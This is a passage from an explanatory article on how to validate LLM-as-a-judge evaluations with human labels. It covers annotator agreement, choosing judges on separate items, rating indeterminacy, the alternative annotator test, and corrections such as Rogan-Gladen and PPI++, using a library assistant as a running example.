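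Abeliuk and colleagues gave annotators and judges the same definitions of technicality and helpfulness. They also told annotators not to favour longer answers and not to share scores until everyone had finished. A placeholder replaced the user's name wherever it appeared in an answer, so annotators couldn't react to the name. The library should also hide which assistant wrote an answer and what the judge decided, because either could influence the annotator.

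Four of the five annotators in the study of names were its authors, who knew what result they hoped for. To check whether this had inflated agreement, Abeliuk and colleagues compared pairs of authors with pairs that included the outside annotator. The outsider agreed with the authors at least as well as the authors agreed with one another. For technicality, the rank correlation was 0.35 for pairs that included the outsider and 0.28 for pairs of authors. This suggests that using authors as annotators did not inflate agreement, but the comparison relies on only one outsider.

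The number of ratings per item matters as well as the number of annotators. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, simulated people deciding whether to allow or remove content. With one rating per item, the decision differed from that of the whole population of raters on 30% of items. Increasing the ratings per item from one to three improved the choice of judge more than any other change in the simulation.

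More annotators won't help if they all lack the necessary knowledge. Chehbouni and colleagues cite a study in which annotators labelled data from marginalised communities, and those familiar with gang-related activity disagreed strongly with those who weren't. For the library, a librarian is the right person to decide whether an answer about recalls is correct, but a first-year student may be a better judge of whether it is clear.

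### Separate items for tuning and testing

Teams usually try several judge models and prompts and keep the one that agrees best with people. If they report its agreement on the items they used to choose it, the figure will be too high. Suppose the library tries ten judges on 21 labelled answers, and each judge would be right on 80% of all answers. If their errors are independent, the best of the ten will score about 92% on average through luck. Its expected score on new answers is still 80%.

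The remedy is to choose the judge on one set of items and measure its agreement on another. Ramineni and colleagues used 21 labelled examples to compare judges and prompts and kept 86 for the final test (a total of 107, although they report labelling 100). However, the kappas in the table above come from the full set, including the examples used to choose the judge, so they may be a little high.

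Other teams use the same items for both purposes. For each of their two scales, Abeliuk and colleagues report the judge that correlated best with their annotators. In *Automatic multimodal UX improvement recommendations from LLM agent user simulations* (2026), Chowdhury, Wu and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to decide whether generated suggestions for improving a website were useful. On 43 suggestions that people had also labeled, it accepted 43% of those that people had rejected. The researchers added a sentence telling it to be more conservative, and kappa rose from 0.40 to 0.48. They describe no second set of human labels, so some of the improvement may be specific to these 43 suggestions.

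### Comparing the judge with people

A kappa of 0.5 may be poor for a task on which people nearly always agree and good for one on which they often differ. Researchers therefore compare how well the judge agrees with humans to how well the humans agree with each other. This can be misleading when they compare the judge's scores with an average of several human scores but compare the humans' scores with one another individually.

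Three people rated each of the 198 answers in the study of names. Abeliuk and colleagues compared the judges with the average of the three ratings and found higher correlations than between pairs of annotators. They attribute this to averaging, which smooths out individual annotators' errors. The size of that effect is easy to estimate. If any two annotators have a correlation of r, and their errors are independent, another annotator of the same kind will have a correlation with the average of k ratings of

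r × √k / √(1 + (k − 1) × r).

For technicality, r is 0.342. With three ratings, the formula gives 0.342 × 1.732 / √1.684, or about 0.46. An ordinary annotator would therefore also seem to agree better with the average than with another annotator.

| Comparison | Technicality | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| One annotator with another | 0.34 | 0.15 |
| One annotator with the average of three others (estimated) | 0.46 | 0.23 |
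| Judge with the average of three annotators | 0.57 | 0.43 |

Averaging explains about half of the judge's apparent lead on technicality and about a quarter of its apparent lead on helpfulness. The rest may come from an LLM applying a definition more consistently than a person does, or from the researchers picking the best of several judges. The helpfulness result is weak support for the judge because two people who rated the same answer hardly agreed on how helpful it was.

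It would be fairer to compare the judge with one annotator at a time, on the same items used to compare the annotators with each other. In Au and Noronha's study of philosophical arguments, GPT-4o judged whether a model had given way to the argument. Its kappa with human labels was 0.514 on 152 items, while two people had a kappa of 0.395 on the 30 items they both labelled. But on those 30 items, the judge's kappa with the two people was between 0.405 and 0.469, so most of its apparent lead came from comparing different items.

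Au and Noronha conclude that the main problem is ambiguity near the boundary rather than a systematic failure of the judge. But with only 30 items, the kappa between the two people has a standard error of about 0.17, so the judge could be noticeably better or worse than a person. The kinds of error can also differ even when the kappas are similar. Two people may disagree in both directions, so their disagreements partly cancel out in an average, while a judge with the same kappa may err only by being too lenient. Teams should therefore report how many items the judge wrongly passed and how many it wrongly rejected.

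Discussion among annotators also affects the comparison. Chowdhury and colleagues' three annotators first worked independently and had a Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement among more than two raters, of 0.38. They then debated their disagreements and changed nine labels, which raised kappa to 0.72. The researchers compare the judge's 0.48 with this later figure and report that it reaches 67% of human agreement. A newer judge, GPT-5.5, scored 0.591, or 82%.

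These percentages understate how well the judges did compared with people working alone, because the annotators had heard one another's arguments and the judges hadn't. Compared with the annotators' first, independent labels, even the older judge would appear to outperform people, though partly because it would be compared with their majority vote. Debate may well produce better labels for testing a judge, but agreement after a debate does not show how well independent people agree.

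### Healthcare studies

Many studies never make such a comparison. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (Li, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) covers 49 studies that used LLM judges in healthcare. The median number of human evaluators was two. Thirteen studies had none, and the median among the other 36 was three. Only eight studies tested for a specific bias, including three that tested the effect of answer order, two that tested whether judges favoured their own output, and one that tested the effect of length.

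Human checks matter more because 27 of the 49 studies used only GPT models as judges. If a GPT model also wrote the medical text, the judge may miss the same errors as the writer, but a physician might notice them.

A few projects did much more, including HealthBench, which involved 262 physicians, and MedHELM, which involved 49 clinicians from 14 specialties. In HealthBench, models agreed with physicians (F1 scores of 0.57 to 0.71) about as well as physicians agreed with one another (0.57 to 0.73). In MedHELM, the correlation was 0.47 between a panel of LLMs and clinicians, and 0.43 among clinicians. Li and colleagues conclude that disagreement among experts limits how well any judge can score on complex medical reasoning. LLM judges did better on structured documentation, where their agreement with people was 0.82 to 0.93 on the measures the studies used.

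### What LLJ Cards ask teams to disclose

Chehbouni and colleagues propose a standard way of documenting LLM judges. Their LLJ Cards contain 45 questions in five groups:

| Card | Examples of what a team discloses |
|---|---|
| Context | Where the items come from, who will use the results, and the team's own background |
| Evaluation criteria | What the score should measure, how the team chose and validated the criteria, and what they miss |
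| Prototyping | How the team built its test set, whether it included hard cases, which models and prompts it tried, and when it stopped |
| Pipeline | The model's version and date of access, the full prompt, the cost, and how the output becomes a score |
| Evaluation | Measures, baselines, results broken down by group, limitations, and possible harm from wrong scores |

The prototyping card would help readers spot a judge that looks good only because the team tried many judges and reported the best. Chehbouni and colleagues also warn against assuming that a judge validated on one task will work on another, so a team that reuses a published judge should test it again on the new task.

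None of the cards' 45 questions directly asks how many people labelled each item or how well they agreed. The cards also set no minimum level of agreement, because Chehbouni and colleagues argue that the acceptable level depends on the task. The questions come from a review of earlier research rather than a trial, so it is unclear whether answering them improves evaluations or only their documentation.

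### Items with more than one defensible rating

Most validation studies combine the human ratings of an item into a gold label, which is treated as the only correct one. Guerdan and colleagues argue that many items have no single correct label because the instructions allow more than one reasonable interpretation. They call this rating indeterminacy. It differs from ordinary disagreement because one person may consider two labels equally defensible and still have to pick one.

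Suppose an assistant answers the recall question with "You have a week", and annotators mark the answer complete or incomplete. The answer is complete if the user only needs the time limit, and incomplete if the user also needs to know when the week begins. Suppose 40% of annotators would accept only "complete", 30% would accept only "incomplete", and 30% would accept either. If everyone in the last group picks "incomplete", that label gets 60% of the votes and becomes the gold label.

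Suppose we run two judges many times. Judge A would accept each label as often as the annotators do, but it picks "complete" whenever it would accept either label. Its usual verdict is therefore "complete", which the study counts as wrong. Judge B would never accept "complete", and the study counts it as right.

| | Would accept "complete" | Would accept "incomplete" |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators | 70% | 60% |
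| Judge A | 70% | 60% |
| Judge B | 0% | 100% |

Guerdan and colleagues propose asking raters for every label they would accept, called a response set, and comparing judges on these percentages. The mean squared difference from the annotators is 0 for judge A and (0.7² + 0.4²) / 2 = 0.325 for judge B, which reverses their ranking.

Adding more annotators would not solve the problem if each still had to choose one label. The same 60–40 split would appear if 60% of people accepted only "incomplete" and 40% accepted only "complete". Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced choices cannot reveal which labels people would accept unless the task has an option for every combination of labels. With two labels, adding a third option for items where both are reasonable is enough.

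Guerdan and colleagues tested nine commercial LLMs on 11 rating tasks and found that selecting a judge with forced choices can yield one that performs up to 31% worse than one selected with response sets. When eight LLMs labelled toxic comments, Mistral Small ranked first by response sets but seventh by forced choices. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first by forced choices, but its decisions were 30% less consistent with people's than Mistral Small's were.

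These are worst cases, and the toxicity result depends on an assumption. The dataset contains only forced choices, so Guerdan and colleagues had to model how many raters who chose "not toxic" or "hard to say" would also have accepted "toxic". One version of the experiment, with five judges, shows how much this matters:

| Assumed share who would also accept "toxic" | Claude 3.5 Sonnet's consistency with people | Mistral Small's consistency with people |
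|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.61 | 0.06 |
| 20% | 0.68 | 0.52 |
| 30% | 0.55 | 0.84 |

If the true share is 20% or less, a team using forced choices would pick the better of these two judges. So the experiment is good evidence that the method of collecting labels can change which judge gets picked, but weaker evidence that it did so for toxic comments. A team could find out by asking its annotators to mark every acceptable label on at least some items.

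Clearer guidelines can also remove the ambiguity. The library could count an answer about recalls as incomplete unless it says when the week begins. In Guerdan and colleagues' simulations, one rating per item on a fully specified task was as useful for choosing a judge as three ratings per item on an ambiguous one. But some ambiguity should remain visible, because users may want to resolve it differently. Moderators of a children's website may want to remove anything toxic on any reasonable reading, while moderators of a news site may not.

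### Annotators' biases and mistakes

Human labels also reflect who the annotators are. Chehbouni and colleagues cite research showing that annotators' demographics influenced their hate speech labels and that datasets of human preferences reflected mainly Western and majority views. Annotators may also respond to presentation. As described earlier, length, punctuation and other surface features predicted about two thirds of the human votes in MT-Bench. Some of those features may accompany better answers, but a judge chosen to match such votes may also reward the features themselves.

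When bad answers are rare, even occasional mistakes by annotators can distort the results. Suppose 5% of the library's answers are bad, and its annotators miss one in five of them and wrongly reject 5% of the good ones. They will report that 8.75% of the answers are bad. A perfect judge would agree with them on 94% of the answers but have a kappa of only 0.55, so the library might discard it because of the annotators' mistakes.

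Mistakes of this kind matter less when the goal is to choose between judges. In Guerdan and colleagues' simulations, rater errors had a large effect on the estimated share of toxic content but a fairly small effect on which judge came out best, even when raters made errors 30% of the time. Errors in the human labels lower every judge's score, so they often leave the order unchanged. This no longer holds if one judge shares the annotators' bias, because that judge gets credit for making the same mistakes.

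Expert-written answer keys can also contain errors, and these matter more as models improve. Suppose a model correctly answers 49 of 50 physics research questions, but the experts' answers to three of those 49 are wrong.

If nobody checks the key, the model will score 92% instead of 98%, and its apparent error rate will be four times the real one. Wrong keys lower a weak model's score much less, because it would miss many of those questions anyway. Wrong keys can therefore hide real differences between the strongest models.

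If experts review only the answers that differ from the key, they can correct keys that wrongly count against the model, but these corrections can only raise the model's score. This review misses cases where the model and the key make the same mistake, which are more likely if a related model helped write the key. The library should therefore also recheck a random sample of the answers that match its key. Where an answer and the key differ, the librarian should see both without knowing which came from the assistant, and judge them against the lending rules.

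## Statistical tests and corrections based on human labels

Once the library's staff have labelled a sample of answers, the library can use the labels to test whether the judge is good enough to replace a human annotator, and to estimate what each assistant would score without the judge's errors. A judge may do as well as a typical annotator and still inflate the scores by accepting too many bad answers. Conversely, the library can still get an accurate score with the help of a judge that is too poor to replace anyone, if it knows how often the judge errs.

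### The alternative annotator test

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a test for the first use. At least three people and the judge label the same set of items. The test leaves out one person at a time and compares how well that person and the judge each agree with the other people.

Suppose Ana and Ben pass an answer, Carla rejects it, and the judge passes it. With Carla left out, the judge agrees with both remaining people and Carla agrees with neither, so the judge does better. With Ana left out, she and the judge both agree with Ben and disagree with Carla, so they tie, which counts in favour of both.

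For each annotator, let J be the share of items on which the judge does at least as well as that person, and H the share on which the person does at least as well as the judge. The judge wins against the annotator if the data show that

J > H − ε,

where ε is a margin that allows for the judge's lower cost. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for trained annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers. A t-test checks whether the result could be due to chance, with a correction for making several comparisons. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of the annotators.

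The judge can win against a person who does slightly better than it does. Suppose the judge does better than Ana on 10 of 100 answers, worse on 15 and equally well on 75. Then J is 0.85 and H is 0.90, so Ana is ahead. But with a margin of 0.15, the judge clears the threshold by about two standard errors, which is enough to win against her as long as the comparisons with Ben and Carla are about as clear.

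Whether an LLM passes therefore depends heavily on the margin. Calderon and colleagues varied the margin for four LLMs. All four failed on every dataset but one when it was below 0.05, and they nearly always passed when it was above 0.3. A team should choose its margin before it sees the results.

If the library has only one librarian who knows the lending rules well, it can recruit student assistants and test whether the judge agrees with the librarian about as well as the assistants do.

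### Results from 2025 and a later application

In early 2025, Calderon and colleagues tested six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, on ten datasets ranging from restaurant reviews to images of skin lesions. With an ordinary prompt, 25 of the 56 model-dataset combinations passed. At least one model passed on eight of the datasets, and on nine when the researchers also tried other prompts, such as ones with labelled examples.

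The exception was MT-Bench, Zheng and colleagues' set of chatbot comparisons. Most of its items in this experiment had labels from only two experts, so leaving one out left only one person's labels to compare against. That makes the result noisy, so a judge can fail the test even if it is no worse than a person.

The test can also be too easy. In one dataset of summaries, people gave 89% of them the top score for factual consistency. A small Mistral model also gave mostly top scores and passed on that criterion, although its scores across the whole dataset had a correlation of only 0.12 with people's. This is again the problem of rare bad answers, and Calderon and colleagues suggest giving rare labels more weight. Judges also pass more easily when the annotators are careless, so a team should report how well its annotators agreed.

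Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026) used the test in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, which describes in words what individual neurons in a language model respond to. One Gemini model judged which of five descriptions fitted a neuron's behaviour, and another judged which of two descriptions was better. For each task, three graduate students labelled 50 items, and the margin was 0.15. The first judge won against two of the three students and the second against all three, so both passed. For the first judge, J averaged 0.89 and H averaged 0.81, so it did better than the students even without the margin. For the second, J and H were almost equal, at 0.90 and 0.89.

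### Items rated by different people

The alternative annotator test needs people who each label many of the same items. Crowd workers often label only a few items each, and many datasets don't record who gave which label. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *ALTRA-TEST*, describe a version for such data, published in November 2026. It has four steps:

1. Draw a random sample of items, with repeats allowed, and pick three human labels for each.
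2. Measure the agreement among these labels with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance as Cohen's kappa does but works for any number of annotators.
3. Replace one of the three labels on each item with the judge's label and measure the agreement again.
4. Repeat this 300 times.

Disagreement is 1 minus alpha. The judge passes if the replacement increases disagreement by less than 10% in at least 95% of the repetitions. If human agreement is 0.60, disagreement starts at 0.40 and must stay below 0.44. If human agreement is 0.90, disagreement starts at 0.10 and must stay below 0.11, so the test is stricter on tasks where people nearly always agree.

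Omar and colleagues tested 18 judges on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. With a prompt asking for step-by-step reasoning, 71 of 201 judge-dataset combinations (35%) passed. With each judge's best prompt, 95 (47%) passed, but this figure is somewhat inflated because the researchers chose the best of up to five prompts on the same items used for the test. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, passing on 16 of the 20 datasets with at least one prompt.

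Whether a judge passed the test depended more on the task than on the judge. All 11 text judges passed when labeling the sentiment of restaurant reviews, but none passed on a dataset about loneliness. Agreement among the human annotators on that dataset was 0.90, and it fell to 0.61 when the best judge's label replaced one of theirs.

About 100 items are often enough. In simulations with known correct labels, 88% of judges more accurate than the simulated people passed with 100 items, and 98% passed with 200. Fewer than 5% of less accurate judges passed. But those judges were considerably less accurate, and a judge only slightly worse than people would pass more often because of the margin. On real data, judges that passed with 300 items needed about 115 on average. That average leaves out every judge that failed with 300, so a team with a borderline judge should plan for more.

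One image dataset came with independent correct labels, so Omar and colleagues could check the test's results. The test passed eight of the nine combinations of judge and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average annotator, and none of the 36 that were less accurate.

### What a pass leaves open

If people hardly agree with one another, even a useless judge can pass the test. In simulations by Omar and colleagues, a judge that labelled at random started to pass when human agreement fell below 0.1. They recommend using the test only when agreement is at least 0.2.

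A judge can also match the annotators as a whole but not a particular group of them. On a dataset of chatbot conversations rated for safety, four judges passed the test when the researchers pooled all the annotators. When they ran it separately for 13 demographic groups, only one judge passed in every group, and the other three failed among Latinx annotators.

Neither test can detect a mistake that the judge shares with people, such as a preference for long answers.

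The tests also don't account for which system wrote each answer, so they can miss a bias toward one model. Suppose a judge does as well as a typical annotator except in one comparison in ten, where it picks assistant A although people would pick assistant B. With enough items, the judge can still pass the test with a margin of 0.15, but A's win rate will be 10 points too high.

In the study of neurons, a Gemini model wrote the new method's descriptions, and a Gemini model compared them with others, including some from another team's system. A modest preference for Gemini-written text could have helped the new method without making the judge fail a 50-item test.

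### Correcting the raw score

To find such a bias, the library needs the judge's error rates for each assistant, which it can then use to correct the scores. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, explain how to do this with a calibration set of items that both people and the judge have labelled.

The judge's sensitivity is the share of good answers that it passes, and its specificity is the share of bad answers that it rejects. Let θ be the true share of good answers. The raw rate, which is the share of all answers that the judge passes, includes good answers that it rightly passes and bad ones that it wrongly passes:

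raw rate = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity).

Solving for θ gives the correction:

θ = (raw rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this formula in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test.

Suppose the judge passes 70% of the answers from each of two assistants but is more lenient with the second.

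| | Raw rate | Sensitivity | Specificity | Corrected rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First assistant | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 / 0.70 = 0.714 |
| Second assistant | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.30 / 0.55 = 0.545 |

The assistants appear tied, but the first is 17 points better. The judge might be lenient toward the second assistant because they belong to the same model family, or because that assistant's wrong answers sound more convincing. The correction works the same way in both cases.

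The raw rate can be too low as well as too high. It is slightly too low for the first assistant because the judge wrongly rejects more of its answers than it wrongly passes.

The formula treats the human labels as correct, so it can only estimate the score the annotators would have given. It also needs a judge that does better than chance, because otherwise the denominator is zero or negative.

Lee and colleagues tested the correction on human votes from Chatbot Arena, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge. For each of six models, they used 10% of the comparisons for calibration and estimated the model's win rate on the rest. The correction reduced the average bias over 100 random splits to close to zero for all six models.

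### The confidence interval

The corrected rate is uncertain because the library has judged only a sample of answers and has estimated the judge's error rates from another sample. With n judged answers, and m₁ good and m₀ bad answers in the calibration set, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

[p(1 − p) / n + θ² × s(1 − s) / m₁ + (1 − θ)² × c(1 − c) / m₀] / (s + c − 1)²,

where p is the raw rate, s the sensitivity and c the specificity. The 95% interval extends about 1.96 times the square root of this on either side. Lee and colleagues also make a small adjustment for small samples.

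Suppose the library has 1,000 judged answers from the first assistant, plus a calibration set of 100 good and 100 bad ones. The margin of error is about 3 points either way for the raw rate and about 8 for the corrected rate. For the second assistant, the corrected rate's margin is about 10 points because the judge is less accurate for that assistant. In Lee and colleagues' simulations, intervals around the raw rate almost never contained the true rate, while the corrected intervals did so about 95% of the time. The corrected intervals were also reliable on Chatbot Arena, but they were 18 to 27 points wide, too wide to rank similar models.

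The library can narrow the interval a little by choosing how many good and bad answers to include in the calibration set. When the judge is fairly accurate, the best ratio of bad to good answers is approximately

(1 / p − 1) × √((1 − c) / (1 − s)).

For the first assistant, this is 0.61, or about 75 bad and 125 good answers out of 200, which makes the interval only 3% narrower. If the raw rate were 0.85, the formula would give 40 bad and 160 good answers, and the interval would be about 17% narrower.

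Lee and colleagues suggest starting with about ten answers of each kind to get rough error rates, then using the formula to plan the rest. But the library won't know which answers are bad until someone labels them. It can use the judge's verdicts to find likely bad answers, but must then weight the results as described earlier.

### Shared and separate calibration

Labelling a new calibration set for every assistant is expensive, so a team may want to estimate the judge's error rates once and reuse them for all assistants. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows how this can go wrong.

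With shared error rates, the corrected difference between two systems is

(raw rate of B − raw rate of A) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

The denominator, called Youden's index, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that does no better than chance. As long as it is positive, the corrected difference has the same sign as the raw one. A shared correction therefore can't fix a ranking that the judge has reversed, and it makes the false difference larger. If the library used the first assistant's error rates for both assistants, they would both score 0.714 and still appear tied.

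Fiedler compared two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro. A judge, Mistral Large, saw each model's reasoning without the final answer and decided whether it led to the correct choice. The answer key showed whether the judge was right. Fiedler used a third of the questions for calibration and based the shared correction only on Qwen's answers to them. The table shows Gemma's lead over Qwen in percentage points, with 95% intervals.

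| | Mathematics | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| True lead | 0.3 | 4.8 |
| Raw verdicts | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) |
| Shared calibration | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) |
| Separate calibration | −3.7 (−17.6 to 8.1) | −0.2 (−63.5 to 52.8) |

In biology, the judge accepted 99% of Qwen's correct answers but only 75% of Gemma's. This put Gemma 13 points behind in the raw verdicts, although it was actually ahead. The shared correction increased this false deficit to 33 points, and its interval excluded the true value by a wide margin.

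Separate calibration removed the false certainty but made the interval too wide to be useful. For Gemma, the judge's Youden's index was 0.09, so the correction multiplied any error in the raw rate by about 11. The interval for Gemma's own accuracy ran from 0% to 100%.

Checking whether the judge's accuracy differs between models helps but is not enough. In biology, the difference in Youden's index was clear, and a team that saw it would have had reason not to share calibration between models. In mathematics, the difference was not statistically significant, yet the shared correction still gave Qwen a significant lead when the models were almost tied. A calibration set may be too small to detect a difference in error rates that is large enough to distort a close comparison.

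Fiedler recommends reporting the judge's sensitivity, specificity and Youden's index for each model, with their uncertainty, and making weaker claims when the index is low. But calculating these figures requires human labels for every model, so sharing calibration across models saves little labeling until a team has shown that the judge's error rates are stable across them.

### Prediction-powered inference

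Another method starts from the human labels and uses the judge to make them more precise. Prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, takes a random sample of one system's answers for people to label. In its later version, PPI++, the estimate is

human rate on the sample + λ × (judge's rate on the other answers − judge's rate on the sample).

Suppose people pass 66% of a sample of 200 answers. The judge passes 72% of the same answers but only 70% of the other 1,000, so the sample seems to contain a slightly higher share of good answers than the rest. With λ = 1, the estimate is 0.66 + (0.70 − 0.72) = 0.64. The judge's leniency cancels out because it raises both of its pass rates.

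The original method sets λ to 1, while PPI++ chooses it from the data to minimize the variance of the estimate. If the judge's verdicts are unrelated to the human labels, λ is close to 0 and the estimate is close to the human rate. A poor judge therefore does little to improve or worsen the estimate, but it makes the correction based on error rates unstable.

In Fiedler's mathematics comparison, PPI++ estimated Gemma's lead at −0.9 points (−8.4 to 5.9), using the same number of labels as the shared correction. In biology, it correctly put Gemma ahead but overestimated the lead at 14.9 points (5.9 to 23.7). With Gemma 4 31B as the judge, the estimate was 13.7 points. Both biology estimates used the same calibration questions, so an unrepresentative sample of questions may explain the error better than the choice of judge.

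PPI++ needs human labels for each system. Fiedler proves that adapting PPI++ to reuse one system's labels for another produces the same formula as the shared correction, with the same weakness.

The sample must also have the same mix of good and bad answers as the rest of the test. Suppose the library chooses the first assistant's sample so that half the answers are bad. People pass 50% of the sample, and the judge passes 0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 55%. With λ = 1, the estimate is 0.70 + 0.50 − 0.55 = 0.65, although the true rate is 0.714. The sensitivity-specificity correction still gives 0.714, because the judge's error rates on good and bad answers haven't changed.

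Lee and colleagues prefer their correction for this reason, since teams often collect calibration data separately from test data. But they assume that the judge's error rates stay the same, and in Fiedler's experiment those rates differed between models. When comparing two assistants, the library is better off labelling a random sample of each one's answers and using PPI++.

### How many human labels a judge can save

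If the library has to label answers anyway, it could ignore the judge and report the human rate. Lee and colleagues calculated that, with their correction, a judge whose sensitivity and specificity are equal has to reach about 85% on both before it can improve on human labels alone, even with unlimited judged answers. At 90%, it helps only if the true rate is between about 17% and 83%.

None of the seven judges tested on Chatbot Arena was good enough, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on AlpacaEval, so the result depends on the task as well as the judge.

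That limit applies to the sensitivity-specificity correction and not to PPI++, which can use the human labels directly. With unlimited judged answers, PPI++ makes each human label worth

1 / (1 − r²)

labels, where r is the correlation between the human labels and the judge's. The judge can therefore save at most a share r² of the labels. To cut them by half, r has to be at least 0.71.

The next table shows how many human labels alone would give an estimate as precise as 100 human labels combined with a judge. The numbers hold if half of the answers are good and the library has unlimited judged answers.

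| Judge's sensitivity and specificity | Sensitivity-specificity correction | PPI++ |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 19 | 119 |
| 80% | 56 | 156 |
| 90% | 178 | 278 |
| 95% | 426 | 526 |

PPI++ is always ahead by exactly 100 labels. The other correction uses the human labels only to measure the judge's errors, so it discards the labels' direct evidence about the assistant.

Suppose the library labels a random sample of 200 answers from each of its two assistants and has the judge score another 1,000 from each. If the samples are independent, the 17-point gap has a margin of error of about 13 points with the sensitivity-specificity correction, 9 with the human labels alone and 8 with PPI++. Having the judge score a million more answers would reduce the PPI++ margin only to about 7, because most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the human sample.
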